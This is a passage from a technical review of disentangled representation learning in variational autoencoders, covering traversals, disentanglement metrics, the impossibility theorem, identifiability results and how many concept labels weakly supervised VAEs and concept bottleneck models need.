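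Chen and colleagues also found a better trade-off than with β-VAE. Dropping the penalty on I(x; z) did not significantly change their results, which suggests that the total correlation matters most.

A low total correlation is not enough, however, because a code that ignores the image has a total correlation of zero, as Kim and Mnih point out. The penalty can also discourage the correct code when the properties in the images are correlated. Suppose that 40% of the birds in a dataset have both a hooked beak and webbed feet, 40% have neither, 10% have only a hooked beak, and 10% have only webbed feet. Two latent variables that follow these properties exactly must have a total correlation of at least 0.19 nats. With γ = 35, the setting of Kim and Mnih's best-scoring model on dSprites, this adds at least 6.7 nats to the loss. Training may then favour variables that mix the two properties. Kim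 and Mnih acknowledge that their definition of disentanglement suits artificial images with independent factors better than most realistic ones.

### Naming a variable from a latent traversal

To name a latent variable after training, a person usually makes a latent traversal. The encoder computes the means for one image, the person changes one mean in steps from −3 to 3, and the decoder produces an image for each step. This range contains 99.7% of the values of a standard Gaussian. If only the size of the object changes across these images, the person calls the variable "size".

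In practice, the rows are often harder to read. On CelebA, changing one variable in Higgins and colleagues' β-VAE turned an elderly man into a younger woman. Labelling that variable "age" would leave out sex, and a classifier that used it would respond to both. The plain VAE mixed more properties. One variable changed head direction, facial expression and apparent gender together, and another changed the fringe, baldness and head size.

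One property can also be spread over two variables. In the β-VAE trained on shapes, two variables encoded rotation, roughly as a sine and a cosine, so a given value of either one corresponded to more than one angle. The pattern repeated every 90 degrees for the square and every 360 degrees for the heart, so the same value corresponded to different angles for different shapes.

An unused variable is easy to recognise because the images in its traversal row all look alike and its average KL divergence is close to zero. A missing property is harder to notice because a traversal shows only what the decoder can generate. If the images are blurred, a person cannot tell whether any variable affects the tip of the beak.

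The range of the sweep can also mislead. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, point out that some variables take only a narrow range of values. If the standard deviation is 0.1, a sweep to 3 goes 30 standard deviations from the mean, far outside the decoder's training range, and the variable looks more influential than it is. They recommend scaling the sweep to the variable's actual spread. They also say that narrow variables are common under a strong KL penalty, which is surprising, since a standard deviation of 0.1 alone adds 1.8 nats to the KL term and a wider spread could carry the same information with a smaller penalty.

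A single traversal row shows what happens to one image in one trained model. Kim and Mnih argue that a reliable comparison of methods would need many rows, from different images and training runs, and that judging them by eye would be slow and subjective. They consider traversals useful mainly for showing that a model has failed.

A traversal is also limited as a check for classification because it tests the decoder, while a classifier built on the latent variables receives the encoder's output. Higgins and colleagues checked both the decoder and the encoder on the shapes by using traversals and plotting each variable's average value against the true position, scale and rotation. These plots require known factors, or labels that stand in for them.

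### Scoring disentanglement

When the true factors are known, a score can replace visual judgement. In *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, Eastwood and Williams (2018) proposed three criteria: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI).

The calculation starts by training a model to predict each factor from all the latent variables. This can be a lasso regression, a linear model that sets unhelpful weights to zero, or a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The fitted model shows how important each latent variable i is for predicting each factor j, and these values form a table R. Suppose that there are three latent variables and two factors:

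| | Size | Colour | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| z₂ | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| z₃ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Completeness | 0.54 | 0.37 | |

Disentanglement asks whether a latent variable matters for only one factor. Dividing each row by its sum gives shares Pᵢⱼ, and with K factors the score of variable i is

Dᵢ = 1 + (Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ ln Pᵢⱼ) / ln K

A variable's score is 1 if all its importance falls on one factor and 0 if it is spread evenly. The shares for z₂ are 0.29 and 0.71, so its score is 0.14. The overall score is the average of the variables' scores, weighted by each variable's share of the total importance (0.40, 0.35 and 0.25), and comes to 0.70.

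Completeness, conversely, measures how far the prediction of a factor relies on a single latent variable. The formula is the same, but it uses the shares within each column and the logarithm of the number of latent variables. Colour scores only 0.37 because z₂ and z₃ share it equally. Informativeness is the error of the predictions. It is needed because a latent variable can be related to only one factor and still predict it poorly.

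For a person reading a linear classifier, low disentanglement is a worse problem than low completeness. Because z₂ stands for both size and colour, its weight has no clear meaning. With low completeness, the person has to add up several weights to find the effect of colour, but each weight can still have a clear meaning. For example, each of the rotation variables described above can be fully disentangled, although neither gives the angle alone.

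Kim and Mnih note that DCI results depend on settings such as the strength of the lasso penalty. A lasso can also miss a nonlinear relation between a latent variable and a factor. A random forest can detect one, but it also assigns importance to a variable that rises and falls repeatedly as an object grows. Such a variable is of little use to a linear classifier, which gives it a single weight.

Chen and colleagues proposed a simpler measure, the mutual information gap (MIG). For each factor, it finds the two latent variables that hold the most information about that factor, subtracts the smaller amount of information from the larger, and divides the difference by the factor's entropy. The score is the average over all factors. If the best variable holds 80% of the information about size and the next best holds 20%, size scores 0.6. Like completeness, MIG is high when a single variable holds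 most of the information about each factor, even if that variable also encodes other factors. If one variable held all the information about both size and colour and the others held none, MIG would be 1, while DCI's disentanglement score would be 0.

These measures do not always agree. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), a review, describes a large comparison in which five of six measures were correlated on dSprites but only mildly correlated on more realistic images. The sixth sometimes fell when the others rose. A high score on one measure is therefore weak evidence that a person could name the latent variables.

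### Photographs and later variants

The generative factors of photographs are unknown, so the evidence for these methods consists largely of traversals. On CelebA, Higgins and colleagues' β-VAE learned separate variables for head direction, expression, hairstyle, skin colour and image saturation. It did not cleanly separate sunglasses, which InfoGAN, another generative method, sometimes did. Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE also produced plausible traversals on CelebA, but they caution that these are weak evidence of the method's robustness. None of these results shows that the variables cover the properties a classifier would need.

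Later work changes either the decoder or the code. *Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement* describes plain VAEs as poor at disentangling complex data and the best β as practically impossible to find. It pairs a β-VAE with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in many small steps, and uses the diffusion process to increase the code's capacity automatically. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) replaces each continuous latent variable with one chosen from a fixed set of values and keeps FactorVAE's penalty on total correlation. Discrete values suit a factor such as shape, which the Gaussian codes had not captured reliably.

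The losses have changed less. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) combines a weight on the KL term, a target capacity that rises during training and a total correlation penalty in one loss. The plain VAE, β-VAE and FactorVAE are special cases of this loss. Such penalties cannot by themselves guarantee that the variables match the factors, because disentangling is impossible without assumptions about the data or the model.

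Other recent work uses labels. In *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Slavutsky, Beker and colleagues (2026) split the code into a part shared by all the data and a part specific to a labelled condition, such as the patient or the site. A classifier predicts the condition from an image rebuilt with the shared part alone, and training penalises the encoder when the prediction is correct. Slavutsky and colleagues report better separation than earlier methods on synthetic data, images and single-cell measurements of gene activity. However, the labels separate only the two parts of the code and do not give each latent variable within them its own meaning, so a person would still have to name the individual variables.

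## Why unlabelled images do not determine the concepts

A VAE can rebuild its training images well and have independent latent variables without any of those variables matching a property a person could name. This is possible because different sets of latent variables can produce exactly the same images, so unlabelled images give no evidence about which set is right.

### Size and position, or their sum and difference

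Suppose that a program draws a shape from two numbers, its size s and its horizontal position p, and that these are independent standard Gaussians. Now define two other numbers:

a = (s + p)/√2

b = (s − p)/√2

Both a and b have mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, which makes them independent because they are jointly Gaussian. So a and b are also independent standard Gaussians.

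A second program can take a and b, recover the size s as (a + b)/√2 and the position p as (a − b)/√2, and then draw the shape as the first program would. With s = 1 and p = 0.5, a is 1.06 and b is 0.35, and both programs draw the same picture. Over many random draws, the two programs produce any given picture with the same frequency.

The description in terms of s and p is easier to read, though. Raising a by 1 raises both s and p by 0.71, so a latent traversal of a shows the shape growing as it moves to the right. The total correlation penalties of FactorVAE and β-TCVAE cannot distinguish the two descriptions, because the total correlation is zero in both.

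### The theorem and its proof

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the same problem arises for any independent latent variables, Gaussian or not. Their theorem assumes at least two latent variables, whose joint density is the product of their separate densities:

p(z) = p(z₁) p(z₂) … p(z_d), with d > 1

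There are then infinitely many one-to-one functions h from codes to codes with these two properties:

- h(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
- ∂hᵢ/∂zⱼ is non-zero for every i and j, almost everywhere, so each new variable depends on all the old ones.

The proof constructs h in four steps:

1. Replace each latent value with the probability of drawing a smaller one. This gives independent variables spread evenly between 0 and 1.
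2. Convert each of these into the standard Gaussian value with the same probability below it.
3. Multiply the list of Gaussian values by an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries. Such a matrix rotates or reflects the values, so they remain independent standard Gaussians, but each now depends on all the others' old values as well as its own.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

For two variables, Locatello and colleagues' construction gives the matrix

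A = [ 1 − 2α, −2√(α(1 − α)) ; −2√(α(1 − α)), 2α − 1 ]

with the rows separated by a semicolon and α anywhere between 0 and 0.5. Setting α to 0.146 gives the sum and difference above, apart from their order and one sign. Every other value of α gives another description that fits the images equally well.

Converting the variables to Gaussians and back extends the result to other distributions. Suppose that size and position are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. If an image has size 0.9 and position 0.6, step 2 turns these values into 1.28 and 0.25. Their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are 1.09 and 0.73, which step 4 turns into 0.86 and 0.77. The new variables are also independent and evenly spread, but each mixes size with position.

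A code that is disentangled with respect to z is therefore entangled with respect to h(z), and which of the two produced the images cannot be determined from the images alone. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), Locatello and colleagues stress that this holds even with infinite data. They also note that a similar result dates from 1999 in nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA), which studies how to recover independent signals from their mixtures.

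The theorem rules out any method that works for every possible source of images, but a method could still work for sources with a particular structure if its inductive biases, or built-in assumptions, match that structure. The theorem covers only independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones.

### Twelve thousand trained models

The theorem leaves open whether existing methods have the right biases, so Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, including dSprites, 3D Shapes and several altered versions of dSprites. They used six VAE-based methods, including β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, with six penalty strengths per method and 50 random seeds per setting. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights. They gave every model the same architecture and ten latent variables,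 and scored disentanglement with six measures.

On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. Because of the seed, a run with a poor setting often scored higher than a run with a good one. Locatello and colleagues fixed the penalty strengths in advance, so some methods might have done better with other values, but no method was consistently best across datasets and scores.

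This variation would matter less if a person could pick out the good runs without labels. Locatello and colleagues tried using reconstruction error, KL divergence, the ELBO and an estimate of total correlation, but none was reliably related to disentanglement. They then tried choosing a setting by its score on a dataset with known factors and reusing it elsewhere. The table shows how often a model trained with the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly chosen model.

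| Score used for the comparison | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Random choice would give about 50%. The settings transferred poorly, and even a good setting is not enough to pick a good seed. The top left figure is much higher, but reaching it requires known factors for the dataset that the model is supposed to disentangle.

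The penalties act on codes drawn at random from the encoder's Gaussians, but a classifier built on a VAE usually receives the means. In experiments, as the penalty strength rose, the total correlation of the drawn codes generally fell, while that of the means generally rose. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which directly penalises correlations between the means. A model can therefore satisfy an independence penalty and still give the classifier correlated features.

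Finally, Locatello and colleagues tested the common claim that disentangled codes reduce the number of labels needed for later tasks. They trained classifiers to predict the true factors from each model's code, then divided the accuracy with 100 labelled examples by the accuracy with 10,000. This ratio was not reliably higher for more disentangled codes. The test is limited because few of the models disentangled the factors well, and because it did not measure whether people could interpret the codes. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study with over 14,000 models and eight datasets, reached the same conclusions.

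### How a VAE's encoder breaks the tie

On simple images, VAEs often separate factors better than chance, which they would not do if every rotation of the code were equally good in practice. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, trace this to a simplification in the encoder. They prove that rotating the encoder's distribution and the decoder together does not change the ELBO. But an ordinary encoder outputs only a mean and a variance for each latent variable, so its noise must be independent across variables. Suppose an image's code has a standard deviation of 0.1 for size and 0.5 for position. A 45° rotation replaces these variables with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, and the noise in the new variables has a covariance of −0.12. The encoder cannot represent that covariance, so it cannot use this rotation.

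Rolínek and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a decoder that turns two latent variables into three pixel values:

(x, y) → (4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y)

Noise with standard deviations σ_x and σ_y adds an average squared error of 50σ_x² + 3σ_y². When the standard deviations are small, the KL penalty depends almost entirely on their product. With the product fixed at 0.01, the lowest possible error is 0.245, reached by making x more precise than y. If the code is rotated by 45 degrees, the error becomes 30.5σ_x² + 22.5σ_y², and its minimum for the same product is 0.524. This difference illustrates Burgess and colleagues' argument that separate variables make better use of limited precision.

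Rolínek and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of the training problem, the best solutions make the decoder locally orthogonal. Slightly changing one latent variable produces a change in each pixel, and slightly changing another produces a second set of pixel changes. The decoder is locally orthogonal if multiplying the two changes at each pixel and adding up the products over all pixels gives zero. Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses its directions in a similar way.

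Their experiments support the explanation. On dSprites, a β-VAE had an average disentanglement score of 0.33, but only 0.12 when its encoder could also output covariances. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) reports a similar test with an even more flexible encoder. The DCI disentanglement score fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3D Shapes, although the pressure towards independent latent variables was the same.

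The bias is real but weak, as a score of 0.33 is far from 1. It also favours directions that differ in their effect on the pixels, which need not be the generative factors. In the linear case, if two variables have orthogonal effects of equal size, every rotation gives the same error, so the mechanism does not favour any of them.

### Assumptions that make recovery possible

Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, prove that two assumptions are enough to guarantee unsupervised disentanglement. The first is local isometry, meaning that a small step in any direction in the code changes the image by an equal distance. The second is that the factors are sufficiently non-Gaussian.

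Each assumption blocks a different way of mixing the factors. A plain rotation preserves local isometry but changes the distribution of non-Gaussian factors. For example, the sum of two evenly spread variables is more often near the middle of its range than near the ends. Locatello and colleagues' four-step function preserves the distribution but stretches some parts of the code and squeezes others, which breaks local isometry.

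Horan and colleagues' method divides the problem in the same way. Hessian eigenmaps first compares each image with its nearest neighbours to recover the factors up to a linear mixture. Linear ICA then finds the non-Gaussian directions within that mixture. They tested the method on eight sets of 3,000 realistic images from StyleGAN2, an image generator, with two factors varying in each set, and it succeeded on all eight. On images of cats that varied in pose and fur colour, the recovered variables had a mean correlation of 0.97 with the true factors, compared with 0.39 for one of the autoencoders they compared.

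The images in these tests are easier to handle than real photographs. Only two properties varied, and Horan and colleagues sampled them independently and evenly, which guaranteed that the properties were non-Gaussian. Horan and colleagues also point out that almost any set of images has some description that is approximately isometric. The method works only if that description matches the factors a person is looking for, apart from rescaling and linear mixing.

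Simon and colleagues replace isometry with the weaker requirement of orthogonality, plus a technical condition on how factors interact. They prove that independent factors are then identifiable, up to their order and a separate rescaling of each, if at most one of them is Gaussian. The same holds for dependent factors if each has a limited range and every combination of values can occur, even if some combinations are rare. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) treats orthogonality as one of a wider family of restrictions on the image-producing process that can guarantee identifiability.

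Simon and colleagues trained 720 models on synthetic data that met their conditions, and recovery improved substantially when training enforced orthogonality. They present their results as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. But these results are consistent with Locatello and colleagues' theorem, which concerns arbitrary sources of images. The results show what a source must be like for the problem to disappear. An orthogonal model may fit a set of photographs well without the real process being orthogonal, because the theorem implies that other models fit just as well. The condition on combinations is also hard to meet for birds, since some beaks may never occur with some kinds of feet.

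### Adding an observed variable

A different remedy is to record something besides the image, such as its class label. Khemakhem and colleagues proved in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) that such a variable, written u, can make a VAE identifiable. Their model, the identifiable VAE or iVAE, replaces the fixed prior p(z) with one that depends on u:

p(z | u) = p(z₁ | u) p(z₂ | u) … p(z_n | u)

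The main conditions are as follows:

- The decoder never maps two different codes to the same image, apart from noise.
- The latent variables are independent once u is known.
- Each latent variable's distribution belongs to the exponential family, which includes the Gaussian, and has k parameters that can change with u.
- u takes at least nk + 1 different values, and the parameters change across them in sufficiently varied ways.

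If k is at least 2 and some smoothness conditions hold, the data determine the latent variables up to their order and a separate transformation of each.

For example, suppose that size and position both have variance 1 in one class, but position has variance 4 in another. In the second class, the covariance of a and b is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, so they are no longer independent given the class and the model cannot use them in place of size and position. If the classes differ only in their average size and position, however, a and b remain independent within every class and the label does not help. Khemakhem and colleagues treat this Gaussian case as an exception to the stronger result.

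For Gaussians whose mean and variance both change, k is 2, so ten latent variables require at least 21 classes. The 200 bird species could cover up to 99 latent variables, if their distributions differ in enough ways. The four grades left in Koh and colleagues' knee data could cover only one latent variable.

On synthetic data, the recovered variables had a mean correlation above 0.95 with the true ones, but real images are harder. *I Don't Need u* (2021) lists the guarantee's practical requirements: an infinitely flexible model, an encoder that can represent the true distribution of codes for each image, infinite data, and training that finds the best possible solution. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) adds that the prior cannot represent dependence between latent variables once u is known. If u is a bird's species, for example, the prior could not represent a species whose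 males and females differ in both belly and wing colour. The iVAE's encoder also receives u along with the image, which is awkward when u is the class, because the model has to predict the class of a new image.

### The true factors may not be the useful ones

Even if a method is guaranteed to recover the variables that generated the images, a person may want different ones. Simon and colleagues give the example of a ball on a field. Its position can be described by two coordinates along the sides of the field, or by a distance and an angle from a fixed point. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on the field, the two coordinates are independent, so a method that looks for independent factors would choose them. But someone predicting whether a player will shoot may care most about the distance from the goal, which depends on both coordinates.

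Colour raises the same difficulty. A program might set an object's colour with separate amounts of red, green and blue. A model that recovered all three amounts exactly would be fully disentangled, but a birdwatcher's concept "rufous" covers a range of combinations of them. A linear classifier could represent rufous only through a weighted sum of the three amounts, which may not separate it from other colours.

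Identifiable variables are also unnamed. The guarantees allow each variable to be transformed separately, so a high value could mean a large object in one training run and a small one in the next. A person still has to look at traversals or labelled images to find out which.

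## How many labels each approach needs

Unlike unlabelled images, labels can rule out the mixed descriptions that the impossibility theorem leaves open and show which feature stands for which concept. The methods differ in how many images someone has to label and what that person has to record.

### What an annotator has to supply

An ordinary CBM needs a value for every concept in every training image. For the bird photographs, crowdworkers made nearly 3.7 million judgements. Recording the 112 concepts once per species would take only 22,400, but would ignore differences between individual birds.

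A VAE can be trained with fewer labels because it also learns from unlabelled images. Researchers can record the values of the generative factors for a small number of images, or supply pairs of images that share some factors, without recording any values.

| Method | What someone supplies | How much of it |
|---|---|---|
| CBM | the value of every concept | all training images |
| VAE with few labels | the values of the factors | 100 or 1,000 images, plus many unlabelled ones |
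| VAE with pairs | two images that share some factors | all training pairs |

In each case, training the classifier f also takes class labels.

### A hundred labelled images for a VAE

In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained more than 52,000 models to test how much a few labels help models disentangle factors of variation. They used dSprites, 3D Shapes, Cars3D and SmallNORB, the last two of which show cars and toys, respectively, from different angles. A hundred labelled images are 0.01% of dSprites and 0.5% of Cars3D.

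The simplest approach uses the labels only to choose among trained models. For each method, the researchers trained 36 VAEs with different penalty strengths and random seeds, scored them on the labelled images and kept the best. In the earlier experiments by Locatello and colleagues, no score computed without labels had reliably identified the good models. With 100 labelled images, the MIG and DCI disentanglement scores ranked the models much as a test on 10,000 images did. This saves labels but requires training many models and discarding most of them.

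The labels can also enter the loss:

VAE loss + γ Σⱼ [ −vⱼ ln σ(μⱼ) − (1 − vⱼ) ln(1 − σ(μⱼ)) ]

Here vⱼ is the value of factor j rescaled to between 0 and 1, μⱼ is the encoder's mean for latent variable j, σ is the sigmoid function, and γ sets the weight of the labels. The added term has the same form as a CBM's loss for a yes-or-no concept, but it also accepts values between 0 and 1. For example, the third of the six sizes in dSprites becomes 0.4, and the term is lowest when σ(μⱼ) is also 0.4. The researcher decides which latent variable will stand for size before training starts.

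In 70.5% of comparisons with 100 labelled images, training on the labels gave better disentanglement than using them only to select a model. Locatello and colleagues then repeated the test with the kinds of labels a hurried annotator might produce.

| Labels on 100 images | Comparisons won by training on them |
|---|---|
| exact | 70.5% |
| at most five values per factor | 64.8% |
| each value has a 10% chance of being random | 67.5% |
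| only two factors labelled | 50.0% |

Coarse and noisy labels also lowered the disentanglement scores only slightly. With only two factors labelled, training on the labels became the better approach once there were 1,000 labelled images, winning 62.6% of comparisons. Locatello and colleagues therefore advise labelling more factors roughly rather than fewer factors exactly.

The order of a factor's values matters more than their precision. With MIG as the selection metric, training on 100 labelled images won between 53.9% and 64.9% of comparisons, depending on the type of VAE. After the researchers shuffled the order of each factor's values, so that a medium size might come after a large one, it won only 30.5% to 39.5%. Yes-or-no concepts avoid this problem because swapping their two values only reverses the direction of the variable, but it still affects factors such as shape, since squares,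 ellipses and hearts have no natural order.

Locatello and colleagues also trained an encoder on the labelled images alone, with no decoder. On SmallNORB, it disentangled the factors less well than the methods that also used unlabelled images. This encoder resembles a CBM's concept predictor g, so the result suggests that unlabelled images help when labels are scarce. However, the encoder was a small network, while Koh and colleagues' CBMs started with weights learned on ImageNet, which may reduce the number of labels they need.

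### Pairs of images that share some factors

Two neighbouring frames of a video usually differ in only a few respects. A robot arm may have moved one joint while the object, the camera and the background stayed the same. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, use such pairs without telling the model which factors changed, or how many. A training step goes as follows:

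1. The encoder computes a Gaussian for each latent variable in each of the two images.
2. For each latent variable i, the program computes δᵢ, the KL divergence from the first image's Gaussian to the second's.
3. It sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest divergence, τ = ½(max δ + min δ).
4. It treats every variable with δᵢ below τ as shared and replaces that variable's two Gaussians with a single average.
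5. The decoder rebuilds both images, and the program adds the two reconstruction errors to the two KL penalties, multiplied by β.

For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ, the divergence is (μ₁ − μ₂)²/(2σ²). Suppose that there are three latent variables, all with σ = 0.5:

| | Mean, image 1 | Mean, image 2 | δ | Mean after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.08 | 1.1 for both |
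| z₂ | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.25 for both |
| z₃ | −0.5 | 0.9 | 3.92 | unchanged |

The threshold is 1.97, so only z₃ counts as changed. This version, called Ada-GVAE, averages the means and variances. Another version, Ada-ML-VAE, multiplies the two Gaussians, which gives more weight to the more precise one. The two versions performed similarly.

A shared variable can hold only one value for the pair, so the other variables must encode every difference between the images. In the earlier example, a model could describe a shape equally well by its size and position or by their sum and difference. If the size rises from 1 to 2 while the position stays at 0.5, a model that stores size and position needs to change only one variable, but a model that stores the sum and difference, each divided by √2, must raise both by 0.71. When the program is told that only one factor changed, it averages one of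 these two variables across the pair, which makes the rebuilt images worse. The threshold doesn't penalize this mixed code of sum and difference on this pair if the two variables have equal standard deviations, because they differ by the same amount and both count as changed.

Locatello and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, any model that fits the pairs recovers the factors, up to their order and a separate transformation of each. The proof assumes that every pair differs in the same known number of factors, that the factors are independent and continuous, and that different factor values give different images. It also requires, for each factor, two possible sets of shared factors that have only that factor in common. Taken literally, this last condition excludes pairs that differ in one factor out of five, because any two sets of four shared factors overlap in at least three. Yet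 in the experiments the method did better when fewer factors changed. The guarantee therefore explains why pairs can help but, as Locatello and colleagues acknowledge, does not cover the method as people would use it.

The evidence for the method comes from 6,000 models trained on pairs of images and 9,000 trained on single images, across five datasets, including MPI3D's pictures of a real robotic arm. The pair-trained models were consistently better disentangled, and they were competitive with the best unsupervised models chosen with full access to the true factors. Choosing a good pair-trained model required no labels either, because the reconstruction error on the pairs was enough to identify one. Training with a label for one changed factor usually helped when only that factor had changed, but made the results worse when unlabeled factors had changed too.

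In these experiments, the researchers made the pairs by choosing the factor values themselves. The bird photographs don't include such pairs. Repeated x-rays of the same knee might work as pairs, but the position of the leg would change along with the disease.

### Labels for naming the variables

Pair training leaves the latent variables without names, so someone still has to match them to concepts. Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, estimate how many labelled images this takes. They assume that an earlier method has recovered the right variables and that each concept depends on exactly one of them. For each concept, they fit a regression on all the latent variables, with a penalty that pushes all of an unhelpful variable's weights to zero together. They then match the concept to the variable with the largest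 remaining weights.

Their bound can be calculated for a simple case in which the latent variables are uncorrelated and scaled to variance 1, and each concept label equals its variable plus noise with standard deviation s. With ten variables, about 130 labelled images are enough to match every concept correctly with 95% confidence if s is 0.1, and about 1,150 if s is 0.3. The number of variables has a much smaller effect than the noise, since going from ten variables to a hundred with s at 0.1 raises the number of images needed only to about 180.

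The bound also requires that correlations between different latent variables stay below 1/14, or about 0.07. Fokkema and colleagues wanted to handle dependent concepts, but this condition allows only slight dependence, and many bird concepts are strongly correlated. They report that the method also works with few labels when the variables are not fully disentangled, but the bound does not guarantee this.

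### A CBM and a pair-trained VAE on the same images

Kazhdan and colleagues compared the two approaches directly on reduced versions of dSprites (36,864 images) and 3D Shapes (14,000 images). Their CBM had a separate group of outputs for each concept, with one output per value, so it could not predict that a shape was both a square and a heart. Their VAE was the Ada-ML-VAE, trained on pairs of images that differed in a few concepts. They predicted the concepts from its latent variables with gradient boosted trees, a classifier that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

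Kazhdan and colleagues then trained both models with progressively fewer labelled images and measured how often the models got each concept's exact value right. Both needed labels on almost 40% of the training images to exceed 60% accuracy on average, which is nearly 15,000 images for dSprites and 5,600 for 3D Shapes. The CBM used its labels more efficiently overall. They think this is probably because its training directly rewards accurate concept predictions.

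An accuracy of 60% is better than it sounds, because random guessing would average 15% on dSprites and 21% on 3D Shapes. The reduced dSprites also has 16 positions in each direction, and a prediction off by one position counts as wrong. A person using the model might be content to know that an object is near the left edge, which would probably take fewer labels to learn.

The third method in the study, which reads concepts from a trained classifier, used only 500 labelled images. It predicted shape well when the classifier's task was to name the shape. It predicted a concept less accurately when the task depended less on that concept's exact value. For example, a classifier that only has to distinguish hearts from other shapes can do so without telling squares from ellipses.

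### Concepts that change many pixels

Kazhdan and colleagues also tested whether a VAE neglects concepts that have little effect on the image. They call a concept "loud" if changing only that concept alters the pixels a lot. They made two versions of dSprites, each with four positions in each direction. The positions were ten steps apart in the loud version and adjacent in the quiet version. Both versions had the same number of images and the same number of values per concept.

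With loud positions, the pair-trained VAE learned shape, scale and rotation much less well. Encoding position reduced reconstruction error so much that the VAE learned the other three properties late or not at all. The CBM was far less affected because its loss has a separate term for each concept. A wrong "hooked beak" prediction adds as much to that loss as an equally wrong "blue sky" prediction, even if the beak covers only a few pixels. A CBM can still miss a small beak because it is hard to see.

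How much a colour concept affects a VAE's reconstruction error depends on the colours. Kazhdan and colleagues made each shape either green or a second colour, and varied the second colour. If the error is the squared difference in red, green and blue values, mistaking green for purple adds 3 per pixel, mistaking it for blue adds 2, and mistaking it for turquoise adds only 0.72. The choice of colours strongly affected how well the models learned the colour concept. Kazhdan and colleagues see this as a fairness problem, since a VAE may represent some colour differences well and others badly.

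Pairs do not remove this bias. Even if two photographs differ only in the tip of the beak, storing that difference improves only a few pixels of the reconstruction.

### How far the comparison reaches

The 40% figure comes from computer-generated images in which the concepts are independent and every combination occurs. In photographs, correlated concepts may make labels easier to predict, as the species-wide bird labels do, without making the concepts easier to find in the images.

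The two models also received different kinds of supervision. A concept label gives a concept's value, while a pair of images shows only that some values are the same in both. Someone who can film a moving object gets thousands of pairs with little effort, but labelling thousands of images takes days. Equal shares of labelled data therefore do not take equal effort to collect. Kazhdan and colleagues describe training both models on progressively smaller labelled sets. If the VAE saw no other images, it could not use its main advantage, which is learning from unlabelled images.

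The boosted trees also need concept labels, so a low score could mean either that the latent variables lack the concept or that the trees had too few labeled examples. A high score doesn't necessarily mean that any single variable represents the concept, because the trees can combine information from several variables, none of which a person could name.

These differences largely explain why labelling 40% of the images can seem necessary in one study and labelling 0.01% can seem enough in another. The VAEs in the few-label experiments could learn from all the unlabelled images, and they were compared with one another on disentanglement. A model that wins 70.5% of such comparisons may still predict the exact size or position of an object poorly.

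A later benchmark, *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* by Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), compared CBMs, unsupervised VAEs and pair-trained VAEs on versions of dSprites and 3D Shapes with yes-or-no concepts. It used new measures of leakage, including the Oracle Impurity Score, but did not vary the number of labels. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues conclude that concept labels alone may not be enough to keep information about other concepts out of a feature. Kazhdan and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their results do not show whether labels are enough.

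### Concept bottlenecks with few concept labels

CBMs can learn from images without concept labels too. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector. All their training images have class labels, but only some have concept labels. For the rest, the program produces two sets of provisional labels:

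- It finds the most similar labelled images and averages their concept labels, giving closer images more weight. If the nearest neighbour has a hooked beak and another, twice as far away, does not, the label for "hooked beak" is 0.67.
- It compares each concept's vector with every location in the image, averages the similarities and marks the concept as present if the average exceeds a threshold.

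A loss term penalises disagreement between the two sets, to tie each concept to visible parts of the image. The table gives results for the birds and a collection of skin lesions. The last row shows an ordinary concept embedding model trained with all the concept labels.

| Images with concept labels | Bird concepts | Bird species | Skin concepts | Skin diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one per class | 89.0% | 66.7% | 66.6% | 66.8% |
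| 10% | 90.9% | 67.7% | 73.7% | 70.1% |
| 20% | 92.1% | 70.1% | 76.5% | 74.6% |
| all | 96.4% | 79.8% | 77.2% | 75.9% |

With a fifth of the labels, the skin model nearly matched its fully labelled version, but the bird model was still almost ten points behind its own on species. *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) also applies semi-supervised training to medical images, which take experts' time to label.

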